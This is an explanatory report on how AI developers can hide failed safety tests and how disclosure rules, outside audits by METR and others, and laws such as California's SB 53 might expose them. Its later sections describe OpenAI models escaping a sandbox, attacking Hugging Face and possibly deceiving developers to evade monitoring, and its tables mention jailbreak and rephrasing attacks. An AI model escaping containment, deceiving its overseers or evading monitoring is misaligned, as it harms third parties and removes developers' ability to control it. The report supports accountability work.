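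The table omits some of STREAM's criteria, including forecasts of when the next model might cross a threshold. Forecasts help governments prepare, but a reader doesn't need them to check a claim about the current model.

### One claim, rewritten

Suppose the company behind the invented assistant advertises, "Our assistant meets our weapons safety standard and has passed six separate tests." The assistant did pass six tests, but the company had planned ten. Of the other four, the assistant failed two, and the company abandoned one and withheld one for security reasons.

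Each test was to have 500 requests, and the company had set a limit of four harmful answers per test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 2 per cent would have only about a 3 per cent chance of staying within that limit. The inventory gives the number of harmful answers in each test and the highest true rate that the result leaves open at the 95 per cent confidence level:

| Test | Harmful answers | Highest rate not ruled out | Outcome |
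|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests in English | 0 of 500 | 0.6% | Passed |
| Direct requests in Spanish | 1 of 500 | 0.9% | Passed |
| Direct requests in Portuguese | 2 of 500 | 1.3% | Passed |
| Requests hidden in uploaded files | 1 of 500 | 0.9% | Passed |
| Requests framed as fiction | 3 of 500 | 1.5% | Passed |
| Requests split over several messages | 4 of 500 | 1.8% | Passed |
| Requests rephrased after a refusal | 31 of 500 | 8.3% | Failed |
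| Published jailbreaks | 58 of 500 | 14.2% | Failed |
| Spoken requests | 3 of 140 | 5.4% | Abandoned |
| Specialist biology requests | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |

A checkable version of the advertisement might read:

> "In March and April, we tested version 4.2 of our assistant, with its filters on, against weapons requests. On 1 March, we had published our plan for ten tests and our limit of 4 harmful answers in 500 requests. The assistant met the limit in six tests and failed two, giving harmful answers to 6.2 per cent of requests rephrased after a refusal and 11.6 per cent of requests that used published jailbreaks. We abandoned the test of spoken requests because of faulty speech recognition. We are withholding the biology test for security reasons, but an outside institute has seen the full result. We ran no other tests of weapons requests on this version. This claim lapses if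 we change the model or its filters."

The new version is much less attractive as advertising but more useful. It gives customers fairly good evidence about whether staff will get harmful answers to plain requests in Portuguese, and customers worried about determined attackers can see that the assistant isn't safe enough.

The inventory also helps readers judge the company's excuses. When the company abandoned the test of spoken requests, the assistant had already given three harmful answers in 140 requests and could give only one more in the remaining 360 and still pass. The speech recognition may have been faulty, as the company said, but a reader would have good reason to ask for the error log.

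For the biology test, it matters when the company decided to keep the result secret. If the plan of 1 March already marked the test as confidential, the company didn't make that decision because of a bad score. The outside institute could confirm that the plan did so and state whether the assistant met the limit. If publishing a failure would show attackers where to look, the institute might have to keep the outcome secret until the company had fixed the problem. Readers should then treat the test as unresolved, not as a seventh pass.

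Whether the assistant "meets our weapons safety standard" now depends on the wording of the standard. If it requires the assistant to pass every planned test, the company has to drop the claim. If it requires only "appropriate testing", the claim may still be literally true, but readers can see how little the standard requires.

### Committing to a test plan in advance

The rewritten claim relies on a plan that the company published before testing. Many companies would not want to publish a full plan, because it might contain the test questions. A cryptographic commitment lets them prove later what the plan contained without revealing it at the start.

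The method uses a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 characters. If someone changes a single comma in the file, the code changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same code. The company joins its plan to a long random string and calculates

code = H(random string + plan),

where H is the hash function. It publishes the code in a dated public record and keeps the plan and the string private. After the tests, it gives both to the public or to an auditor, who repeats the calculation. If the codes match, the plan existed by that date and the company hasn't altered it since.

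The random string prevents guessing. Without it, if the plan were a standard form with only the pass mark unknown, an outsider could calculate the code for every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which code matched.

A commitment does not prove that the company ran no other tests, because the code depends only on the contents of one file, and the company could have run tests before writing it. Suppose the company has a pool of 500 questions, and its assistant reliably gives harmful answers to 10 of them. A random selection of 50 questions would have about a 35 per cent chance of missing all 10. But if the company first tried the whole pool in private, it could write a plan containing only questions from the 490 that the assistant answers safely. The assistant would then be certain to pass, and the commitment would still correctly show that the plan was written before the official test.

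If an outsider drew the 50 questions at random after the company had committed to the pool, the chance would return to 35 per cent, as long as the company hadn't chosen the pool in the same way or trained the assistant on it.

A company could also commit to several plans and reveal only the one its model passed. A single public register of numbered commitments would discourage this if companies eventually had to open every entry, because readers would notice any that stayed closed. A company could log its test runs in a chain, where each entry includes a code computed from the previous one. Deleting a bad run from the middle would break the chain, provided the company had regularly published the latest code. An engineer could still run a test on another computer and never log it. Finding that run would require access to the company's other records or someone willing to talk about it.

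Giving the plan to a regulator in confidence is simpler than publishing a hash of it, and the regulator can also comment on whether the plan is any good. But once the company reveals the file, anyone can check it against the hash without having to trust the regulator.

Either method can leave a company free to change a bad plan. STREAM allows evaluators to change a registered interpretation when new factors emerge, provided they acknowledge the change.

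### Security, cost and other objections

The most serious objection to full disclosure is that it could help someone build a weapon or get past a safeguard. STREAM therefore lets a company leave out sensitive details without losing marks if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then provides a statement for the system card.

An institute's statement about a company's testing is useful only if it is specific. "We reviewed the company's testing" could mean that the institute only read a summary. The institute would need to state what it saw, whether the results were complete and whether they supported the company's conclusion. Very little of the minimum disclosure is dangerous. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many tests a company ran, when it set the threshold or who reviewed the results. In the rare case where even a test's subject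 is sensitive, the inventory can list "one further test, subject withheld".

Companies can make a similar argument about trade secrets. Elicitation methods can be commercially valuable because those that bring out a model's dangerous abilities may also improve its ordinary performance. A list of the versions tested might also reveal release dates. STREAM lets companies protect proprietary methods by sharing them privately, and a company could delay publishing a list of versions until the release. The case for treating a failed test or an old threshold as a trade secret seems weaker. Disclosing either might embarrass the company, but embarrassment is a poor reason to hide evidence from the people who rely on the claim.

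The usual way to stop developers from training their models on published test questions is to keep some questions private. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one such programme, AITE, which tests models on data their developers have not seen. It will start with models that process both images and text. A company could publish a few typical questions and describe how it wrote the rest, while an outsider kept a separate set private. If the model did much better on the company's questions than on equally hard ones from the outsider, the company's score would be suspect.

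When a tester sends held-out questions to a model on the developer's own computers, the developer may be able to record them. The tester therefore needs either an agreement that prevents this or a regular supply of new questions. Keeping the questions secret also makes a result harder for others to repeat, so making the test fully public means giving up some of that protection.

The work required for disclosure is a fair concern, especially for small companies. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM so that a company already testing rigorously would not need to do much more. When they wrote sample answers, they found that many criteria took only a few sentences. A complete inventory takes more discipline because staff have to record tests as they run them, but testing software can do much of this automatically. The work also depends on the claim. A small firm that claims only to have run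 one test and reports the result has very little else to disclose, while a company that advertises compliance with a whole safety standard has chosen to make a claim that requires more disclosure.

The minimum disclosure could also turn into a box-ticking exercise. STREAM tries to prevent this by asking specific questions instead of vague ones, for example by requiring disclosure of the qualifications of the people who wrote an answer key. Reuel and colleagues still worry about "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as evidence of good testing. Partly for this reason, their tool gives no letter grades or pass marks, but they accept that they can't fully prevent people from mistaking complete paperwork for good testing.

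A company might also hide its failures by disclosing too much. If it added 400 easy tests to the ten in the example, it could advertise a pass rate of 99 per cent, and the two failures would be hard to find in a long annex. The disclosure should therefore put failed, abandoned and withheld tests next to the main claim, as the rewritten advertisement does, and report each type of risk separately.

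## Can outside auditors find what a company leaves out?

Outside auditors can find tests a company left out, but only if they can search its original records and decide for themselves what to look for. If they see only what the company hands over, they can still spot mistakes and weak arguments, but they will usually miss a failed run that nobody mentions. In 2026, the research organisation METR got unusually deep access to Anthropic. It found that the company had been less sure in private than in public about how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

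### What an auditor needs

The company that ran its test of 50 weapons requests three times published only the clean run. To find the other two, an auditor has to start from records that nobody prepared for the audit, such as the usage logs of the computers that run the model. The auditor can then check whether each run in the logs also appears in the company's test inventory.

Whether an auditor finds omitted runs depends largely on which list the auditor starts from. Suppose the logs contain 200 runs and the company left 12 of them out of its inventory. An auditor who picks runs from the inventory and confirms they took place will never find a missing one. An auditor who picks 30 runs at random from the logs and looks them up in the inventory has about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one of the 12. If the company left out only two runs, the chance falls to about 28 per cent, so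 it would be better to compare the two lists in full. Neither method will find a run on a computer that the logs don't cover. To learn of such a run, the auditor has to talk to staff, who may mention it.

Logs don't contain results of tests the company never ran, so the auditor also needs the right to choose tests, such as trying the assistant in Portuguese or rephrasing requests after a refusal. The company also has less opportunity to prepare the model for questions it doesn't know in advance.

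Some tests need a version of the model without safeguards. Bowen and colleagues didn't have one, so they had to use mild chemistry questions instead. An auditor who had such a version could ask about the dangerous subjects directly, then repeat the test with the safeguards on.

Outside audits take time and computing power. To be 95 per cent confident that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 0.1 per cent of requests, an auditor needs about 3,000 independent requests with no harmful answers, and another 3,000 for each further type of risk. Investigating why a model misbehaved takes more time and computing power. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The most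 thorough investigations would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

Finally, the auditor must be free to publish. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. An auditor who finds the two failed runs but can't disclose them may have helped the company, but the buyer still won't know about them.

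### Checking what the company hands over

Reviews of Anthropic by the nonprofit METR show how much access matters. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, states that METR had not meant to claim it had audited anything, but its reviews are still among the best public examples of outsiders checking a developer's conclusions about risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the questions were poorly framed. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic's argument overlooked the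 possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely.

METR thought Anthropic's argument was bad but agreed with its conclusion about the risk, because further evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers could see what it had thought of the report before Anthropic revised it.

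The review was less useful for finding omissions. Anthropic's report relied heavily on non-public evidence, some of which METR had seen in other work. But METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

METR also had limited means of finding omissions when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for the model's system card. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access, and Anthropic let it see the model's reasoning. These tests were a useful check on what the model could do, but METR could not tell from the benchmark scores whether Anthropic had left any out. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the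 final text.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) described an even narrower arrangement. The three METR reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and the company could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments, so readers have little reason to think that it softened this review. But a company that can veto reviews could publish only the favourable ones. To rule that out, outsiders would need to know how many reviews it had commissioned.

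### METR's assessment from internal data

METR had far more access for its next assessment, published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to it for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

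METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. It rested largely on an index Anthropic uses to track its models' capabilities. Scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

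Bot Mutiny also reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis. A company that could choose the method after seeing the results could describe its pace of progress as almost unchanged or nearly tripled. Because METR published the range, readers can see how much the result depends on the method. When METR included models from all developers, it got a figure of 1.4. Its possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do.

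METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

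A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so the public statement was literally true on that indicator. But a reader would hardly have guessed from "not yet" that the figure was so close to 2. This mattered because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at roughly a doubling of the pace. METR thought the public report had understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

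In Anthropic's defence, its best estimate was below two, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Even expert outsiders could not have found the discrepancy from the public report alone, because they needed to compare it with the private version.

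### A verdict without most of the evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it did not want confidential information to help its competitors speed up.

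That reason is plausible, since a method that speeds up one company's research could speed up another's. METR's main conclusions were also inconvenient for Anthropic, so the company evidently didn't use its redactions to suppress every unwelcome finding. However, METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's judgement on the evidence where that judgement mattered most.

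The contract did allow METR to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR used these rights to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers at least know that something is missing and roughly what it concerns, which they would not know if a company had left a failed test out of its system card.

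Six weeks earlier, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) had argued for a higher standard. Cotra worked on METR's Hugging Face inquiry but was writing in a personal capacity. She accepts that other scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions on difficult questions, rather than having to trust the evaluators' judgement. If evaluators publish only a verdict, outsiders can't easily tell a competent investigation from a friendly one.

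Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to redact some trade secrets, but she also argues for publication because companies learn about safety mainly from what their competitors publish. This conflicts with the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. Details of how to monitor a model could help every developer make its models safer, but explaining how to speed up research could make the race between developers faster. It is reasonable to redact information that speeds up research more heavily, but some evidence will also be useful for safety, and the company with the secret decides what to remove.

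Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so evaluators should see the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions instead. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". This is much better than asking evaluators to rely on a risk report, but it only partly replaces publication if the company can then remove most of the best evidence from what they publish.

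### Who sets the scope, and who pays

METR's inquiry into the July attack on Hugging Face was limited in a different way, because OpenAI asked for an analysis of only a short period that included many of the key events. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, analysed how OpenAI's models had carried out the attack. Their report was 91 pages long and OpenAI's own account was 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Readers had to rely on OpenAI for the full story of what happened before and after the period the outsiders examined.

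Limiting an investigation's scope can be sensible when the public wants answers quickly, but it also lets a company choose which of its decisions outsiders examine. If the main mistake happened during training, months before an incident, investigators who can examine only the incident may describe the damage in detail without finding the cause.

Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. This could be a problem if related models tend to overlook the same things, though investigators can guard against it by checking a sample of the transcripts themselves. Cotra notes that the report had an appendix on methods but did not include the prompts or code, so outsiders can't simply repeat the analysis.

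METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it access and computing credits. Free credits differ from a fee because METR can't spend them on salaries. If it had paid for the credits, the money would have gone to the company under investigation. The larger worry is dependence on the credits, since a developer could offer fewer after an unfavourable report and few nonprofits could easily find $400,000 for each inquiry. A fixed allowance, agreed before the work starts and not tied to the findings, would reduce this risk.

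Auditors who charge a fee face a more familiar conflict of interest, because reporting bad news may lose them a client. Even if every auditor is honest, a company can gain by privately hiring several and publishing only a favourable report. Suppose an AI system has a serious fault, and each auditor has a 20 per cent chance of missing it, independently of the others. A company that hires five auditors has about a 67 per cent chance of getting at least one clean report.

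To stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms. They would also require auditors to disclose financial relationships and to wait before moving to or from a job in the industry. ISO/IEC 42006 has comparable safeguards, such as a ban on certifiers advising their own clients, but these do not give auditors access to test logs. A public register of every audit a company commissions, including those it stops early, would address auditor shopping more directly.

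### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as third parties rigorously checking what the most advanced developers claim about safety and security. Auditors would also assess each developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. The proposal covers misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several of its 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR, and these organisations could benefit from more demand for audits.

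Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so the proposal sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). For the invented assistant with its two discarded runs, they would probably work out as follows:

| Level | How the audit works | Discarded runs it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system | Runs that the company mentions, or that leave a visible gap in the files it supplies |
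| AAL-2 | Auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | Runs that appear in internal logs, or that staff mention in interviews |
| AAL-3 | Auditors take still fewer assumptions for granted | Perhaps runs missing from the main logs, if other records reveal them |
| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out deception that would materially affect the conclusions | Runs that somebody deliberately hid, if they matter to the claim |

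Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for frontier developers. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 in the near term. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, and they call for research and trials to make them so. METR's November assessment had some features of AAL-2, such as interviews and extensive internal data, but it covered only one kind of risk.

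An audit's level would be useful to a buyer, who would know from an AAL-1 label that the auditor had trusted much of what the company supplied. A label could still mislead if auditors interpreted the levels generously, so the proposal includes a body that would audit the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. It is modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. This would partly answer Desai's question about who checks the checkers.

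Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. For example, an auditor might examine version 4 of the assistant in March, and the company might then change its filters in April. They propose that auditors combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and further checks after major changes. This should catch some selective testing that a yearly audit would miss, such as a company running its best-protected version during the audit and a weaker one afterwards.

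Cotra thinks much of this talk of auditing is premature because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. She would rather outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, than check the companies' arguments. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, stating that audits need meaningful standards to measure companies against.

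The disagreement matters less for selective testing than for risk as a whole. An auditor can already establish from a company's records whether it ran a test once or three times, when it set the threshold and which version it used. But even full access to those records may not settle the scientific question of whether the test measures the danger well.

### California's new rules

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on outside assessment of AI. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organisations", which can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. The state's Government Operations Agency must certify these organisations by 1 January 2028, according to Stan. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors who assess whether systems comply with state law. It also sets standards for the auditors' independence,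 transparency and integrity, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

Certification and registration should make it easier to identify unqualified or compromised auditors, but whether they help auditors find omissions depends on what auditors can demand. A certified auditor that receives only a system card is in much the same position as any other reader, while one with the right to inspect test logs could find the discarded runs. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws.

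In November, the state published recommendations that go much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state should set baseline safety standards instead of the companies. Companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. These proposals would not bind companies until they became law.

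For selective testing, the most important change would be to take the choice of standard away from the developer, so it could no longer satisfy a baseline requirement by writing an easy one. Testing during training could also catch problems that a test just before release would come too late to prevent, such as the Hugging Face attack, which began during one of OpenAI's own tests. But if the state required a test and let the developer choose the prompts, attempts and model version, the developer would keep most of the freedom that makes selective testing possible.

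An objection to state rules is that they fragment standards. In July, Illinois enacted its own law requiring major frontier developers to have an annual independent audit, StateScoop reported. A developer covered by both states' rules might have to pay for two audits of the same model, with different definitions and deadlines. It might also advertise whichever result looked better. The cost is a concern, particularly if each state requires the same evidence in a different form.

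Two audits can reveal more than a single audit if the auditors choose different tests and publish all the results. States could reduce duplicated work by accepting the same test inventory and technical evidence, while leaving each auditor free to run extra tests. National rules could reduce it more simply, and Newsom has called for them. The White House accord commits developers to using outside evaluators, but it is not binding, so for now the states have a reason to act separately.

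## When does an incomplete compliance claim break the law?

Leaving a failed test out of a compliance claim is not automatically illegal. In the US, the omission usually becomes illegal if it makes the claim misleading, or if the company had promised more in a policy that the law requires it to follow. Few laws set a safety standard that a company must meet regardless of what it has promised.

Suppose again that the company behind the invented assistant ran its weapons test three times and published only the clean run. The table shows how three kinds of legal duty would apply to it:

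| Duty | Example | When hiding the two failed runs would breach it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow your own safety policy and describe it truthfully | California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) | If the policy promised to count every run, or the company made a misleading statement about following it | California's attorney general |
| Do not deceive people | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act and state consumer laws | If the omission would mislead a reasonable customer about something important | The FTC, state attorneys general and sometimes private parties |
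| Meet an outside standard | The EU's AI Act | If the testing was worse than the law requires, whatever the company had said about it | The European Commission, for general-purpose models |

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on "large frontier developers", which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

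Each large developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors.

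A developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report gives basic facts such as the languages the model supports and its intended uses. Large developers must also summarize the risk assessments they carried out under their framework, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report.

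These summaries can leave selective testing undisclosed. The law does not require developers to report how many times they ran a test, when they set a threshold or which tests they abandoned, and they may not have to report tests they ran outside their framework. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed the industry's best reporting practices.

Redactions are easier to trace than omissions. A developer can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. These requirements don't apply to failed runs that the developer never included in the report.

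SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they have followed their framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the situation. An engineer who sincerely believed that a software fault had spoiled two failed runs would have acted in good faith, but the company's statement might still be unreasonable if nobody had checked for the fault.

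SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not a failure to comply with the framework, which the law lists as a separate violation. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a good-faith reading of an ambiguous policy could therefore have protected OpenAI's statement that it had complied. But if a court had found that the policy required the missing safeguards, OpenAI could still have been liable for not having them.

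The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. For a company just large enough to be covered, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The law doesn't specify whether a misleading sentence repeated in ten documents counts as one violation or ten.

The attorney general can't see a company's test logs, so the law's protection for employees may matter more than the fine. The law bars developers from punishing staff whose job covers critical safety risks for telling the attorney general about a violation they have reasonable cause to believe occurred. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who knew about the two failed runs could report them, and outsiders have few other ways to learn of a run that is missing from every public document.

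### Why an undemanding policy can be enough

Suppose two large developers each test a model with 500 requests about weapons, get five harmful answers and release the model. The first company promised in its framework not to release a model that gives more than four, while the second promised only to test for misuse and consider the results. The first company has broken SB 53 and the second probably hasn't, even though their test results were the same, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company to promise less.

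A developer's framework has to cover all ten subjects, but the developer could probably satisfy the provision on outside assessors by writing that it uses them "where appropriate". It can also weaken its framework later without the state's approval, though it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of any material change.

Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. One version would have required outside auditors to check each year, starting in 2030, whether developers had followed their own protocols, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law has no such requirement. Late amendments also added the good-faith exception, simplified the disclosures and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a later Assembly analysis.

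The law's supporters can answer that it was meant to make developers disclose their safety practices, not to dictate those practices. The legislature found that the main developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that their reporting was uneven. SB 53 turned those promises into legal duties, and a company with a weak framework must now publish it where customers, journalists and competitors can read it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, still considers the law strong. Governor Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill, so a stricter SB 53 might not have become law.

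SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. KQED found that OpenAI did not have to report its models' July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic harm. A company in that position could truthfully claim to have reported every incident the law required, even though its models had broken into another company.

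KQED adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion in the text is narrower. One type of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes this only during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive it, so the exclusion might not have applied if they had deceived it.

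In August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. Such rules would move SB 53 towards a standard that developers don't set themselves, so a developer could no longer comply simply by promising little. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the cost could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might be needed. A revenue threshold, like the $500 million one in the present law, is one way to limit the burden on smaller companies.

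New York's version, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. It also relies on safety policies that developers write themselves, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of SB 53's 15 days, and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's law, enacted in July 2026, goes further by requiring an annual independent audit, the kind of check that California dropped. An audit would make it harder for a developer to ignore its own policy, but it would do less about a weak policy if the auditor checked only whether the developer had followed it.

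### Misleading claims about test results

General bans on deception apply to companies of any size and don't depend on a published policy. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. This standard fits selective testing well because the overall impression can be false even when every published number is accurate.

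The closest example is the FTC's case against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate and marketed it for many kinds of writing. According to the FTC's 2025 complaint, the underlying model had been trained to classify academic text, and the tool was only 53 per cent accurate in independent tests on general-purpose content. Random guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

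Even a genuine score of 98 per cent on academic papers would not have supported what Workado told its customers. The same reasoning would apply to a company that tested its assistant's refusals only in English and then advertised the assistant as safe in every language. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence so that the FTC can check what the company knew at the time.

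The FTC's order against IntelliVision, which it made final in January 2025, gives more detail about how to test. The company claimed that its facial recognition software had no gender or racial bias and had been trained on millions of faces. The FTC alleged that IntelliVision lacked evidence for the first claim and had trained the software on images of only about 100,000 people, plus altered copies of those images. Extra pictures of the same people can add variety in lighting and angle without adding any new faces.

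The order requires IntelliVision to do competent and reliable testing before making claims about accuracy or bias. It must document the dates, methods and results, how many images and people it used, and how it altered the images. It must also keep information that contradicts the results or calls them into question. That last requirement comes close to a test inventory for a single claim. But the company keeps these records for the FTC and does not have to publish them, so its customers still depend on the FTC to examine them.

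In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton obtained a form of public disclosure in a settlement with Pieces Technologies. Pieces sold software that used AI to summarise patients' conditions for hospital staff, and it advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Paxton's office said it had found the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied breaking the law, and the settlement imposed no fine.

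The meaning of a figure like this depends on two hidden choices: which errors the company counts as "severe" and how it looks for them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a company would need about 300,000 independent summaries without a severe error, and someone able to recognise such errors would have to check each summary against the patient's records. Under the settlement, Pieces must either define any such metric in its marketing and describe how it calculated the result, or have an independent auditor substantiate it. A hospital could use that description to see how many summaries the company had checked.

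All three cases ended in settlements, so no court decided whether the claims were illegal, and the terms bind only the companies that agreed to them. The cases also concerned the accuracy of commercial products, which a regulator can measure fairly easily. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had misled people by calling the risk of a biological attack "low", because there is no agreed way to measure that risk. A regulator would have a better chance of challenging a specific statement, such as "we tested this version" or "the model passed every test".

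### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco under the state's general laws over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The case is mainly about the conditions in which OpenAI tested its models and what it told the public about them.

According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI repeatedly assured users and the public that it monitored its models robustly, and said it tested them in sandboxes (closed computing environments) secure enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage. The state calls these statements misleading, alleging that OpenAI knew its models could behave deceptively and destructively, removed safeguards from them for experiments, and then ignored or missed signs over several weeks that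 they had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". Breaking an internal policy doesn't necessarily violate the published framework that SB 53 makes binding, since a company can have internal rules that it never publishes. But it can help show deception. If a company tells the public that it monitors every test, and its staff know that they have skipped monitoring their own rules require, the company will struggle to argue that the public statement was an honest mistake.

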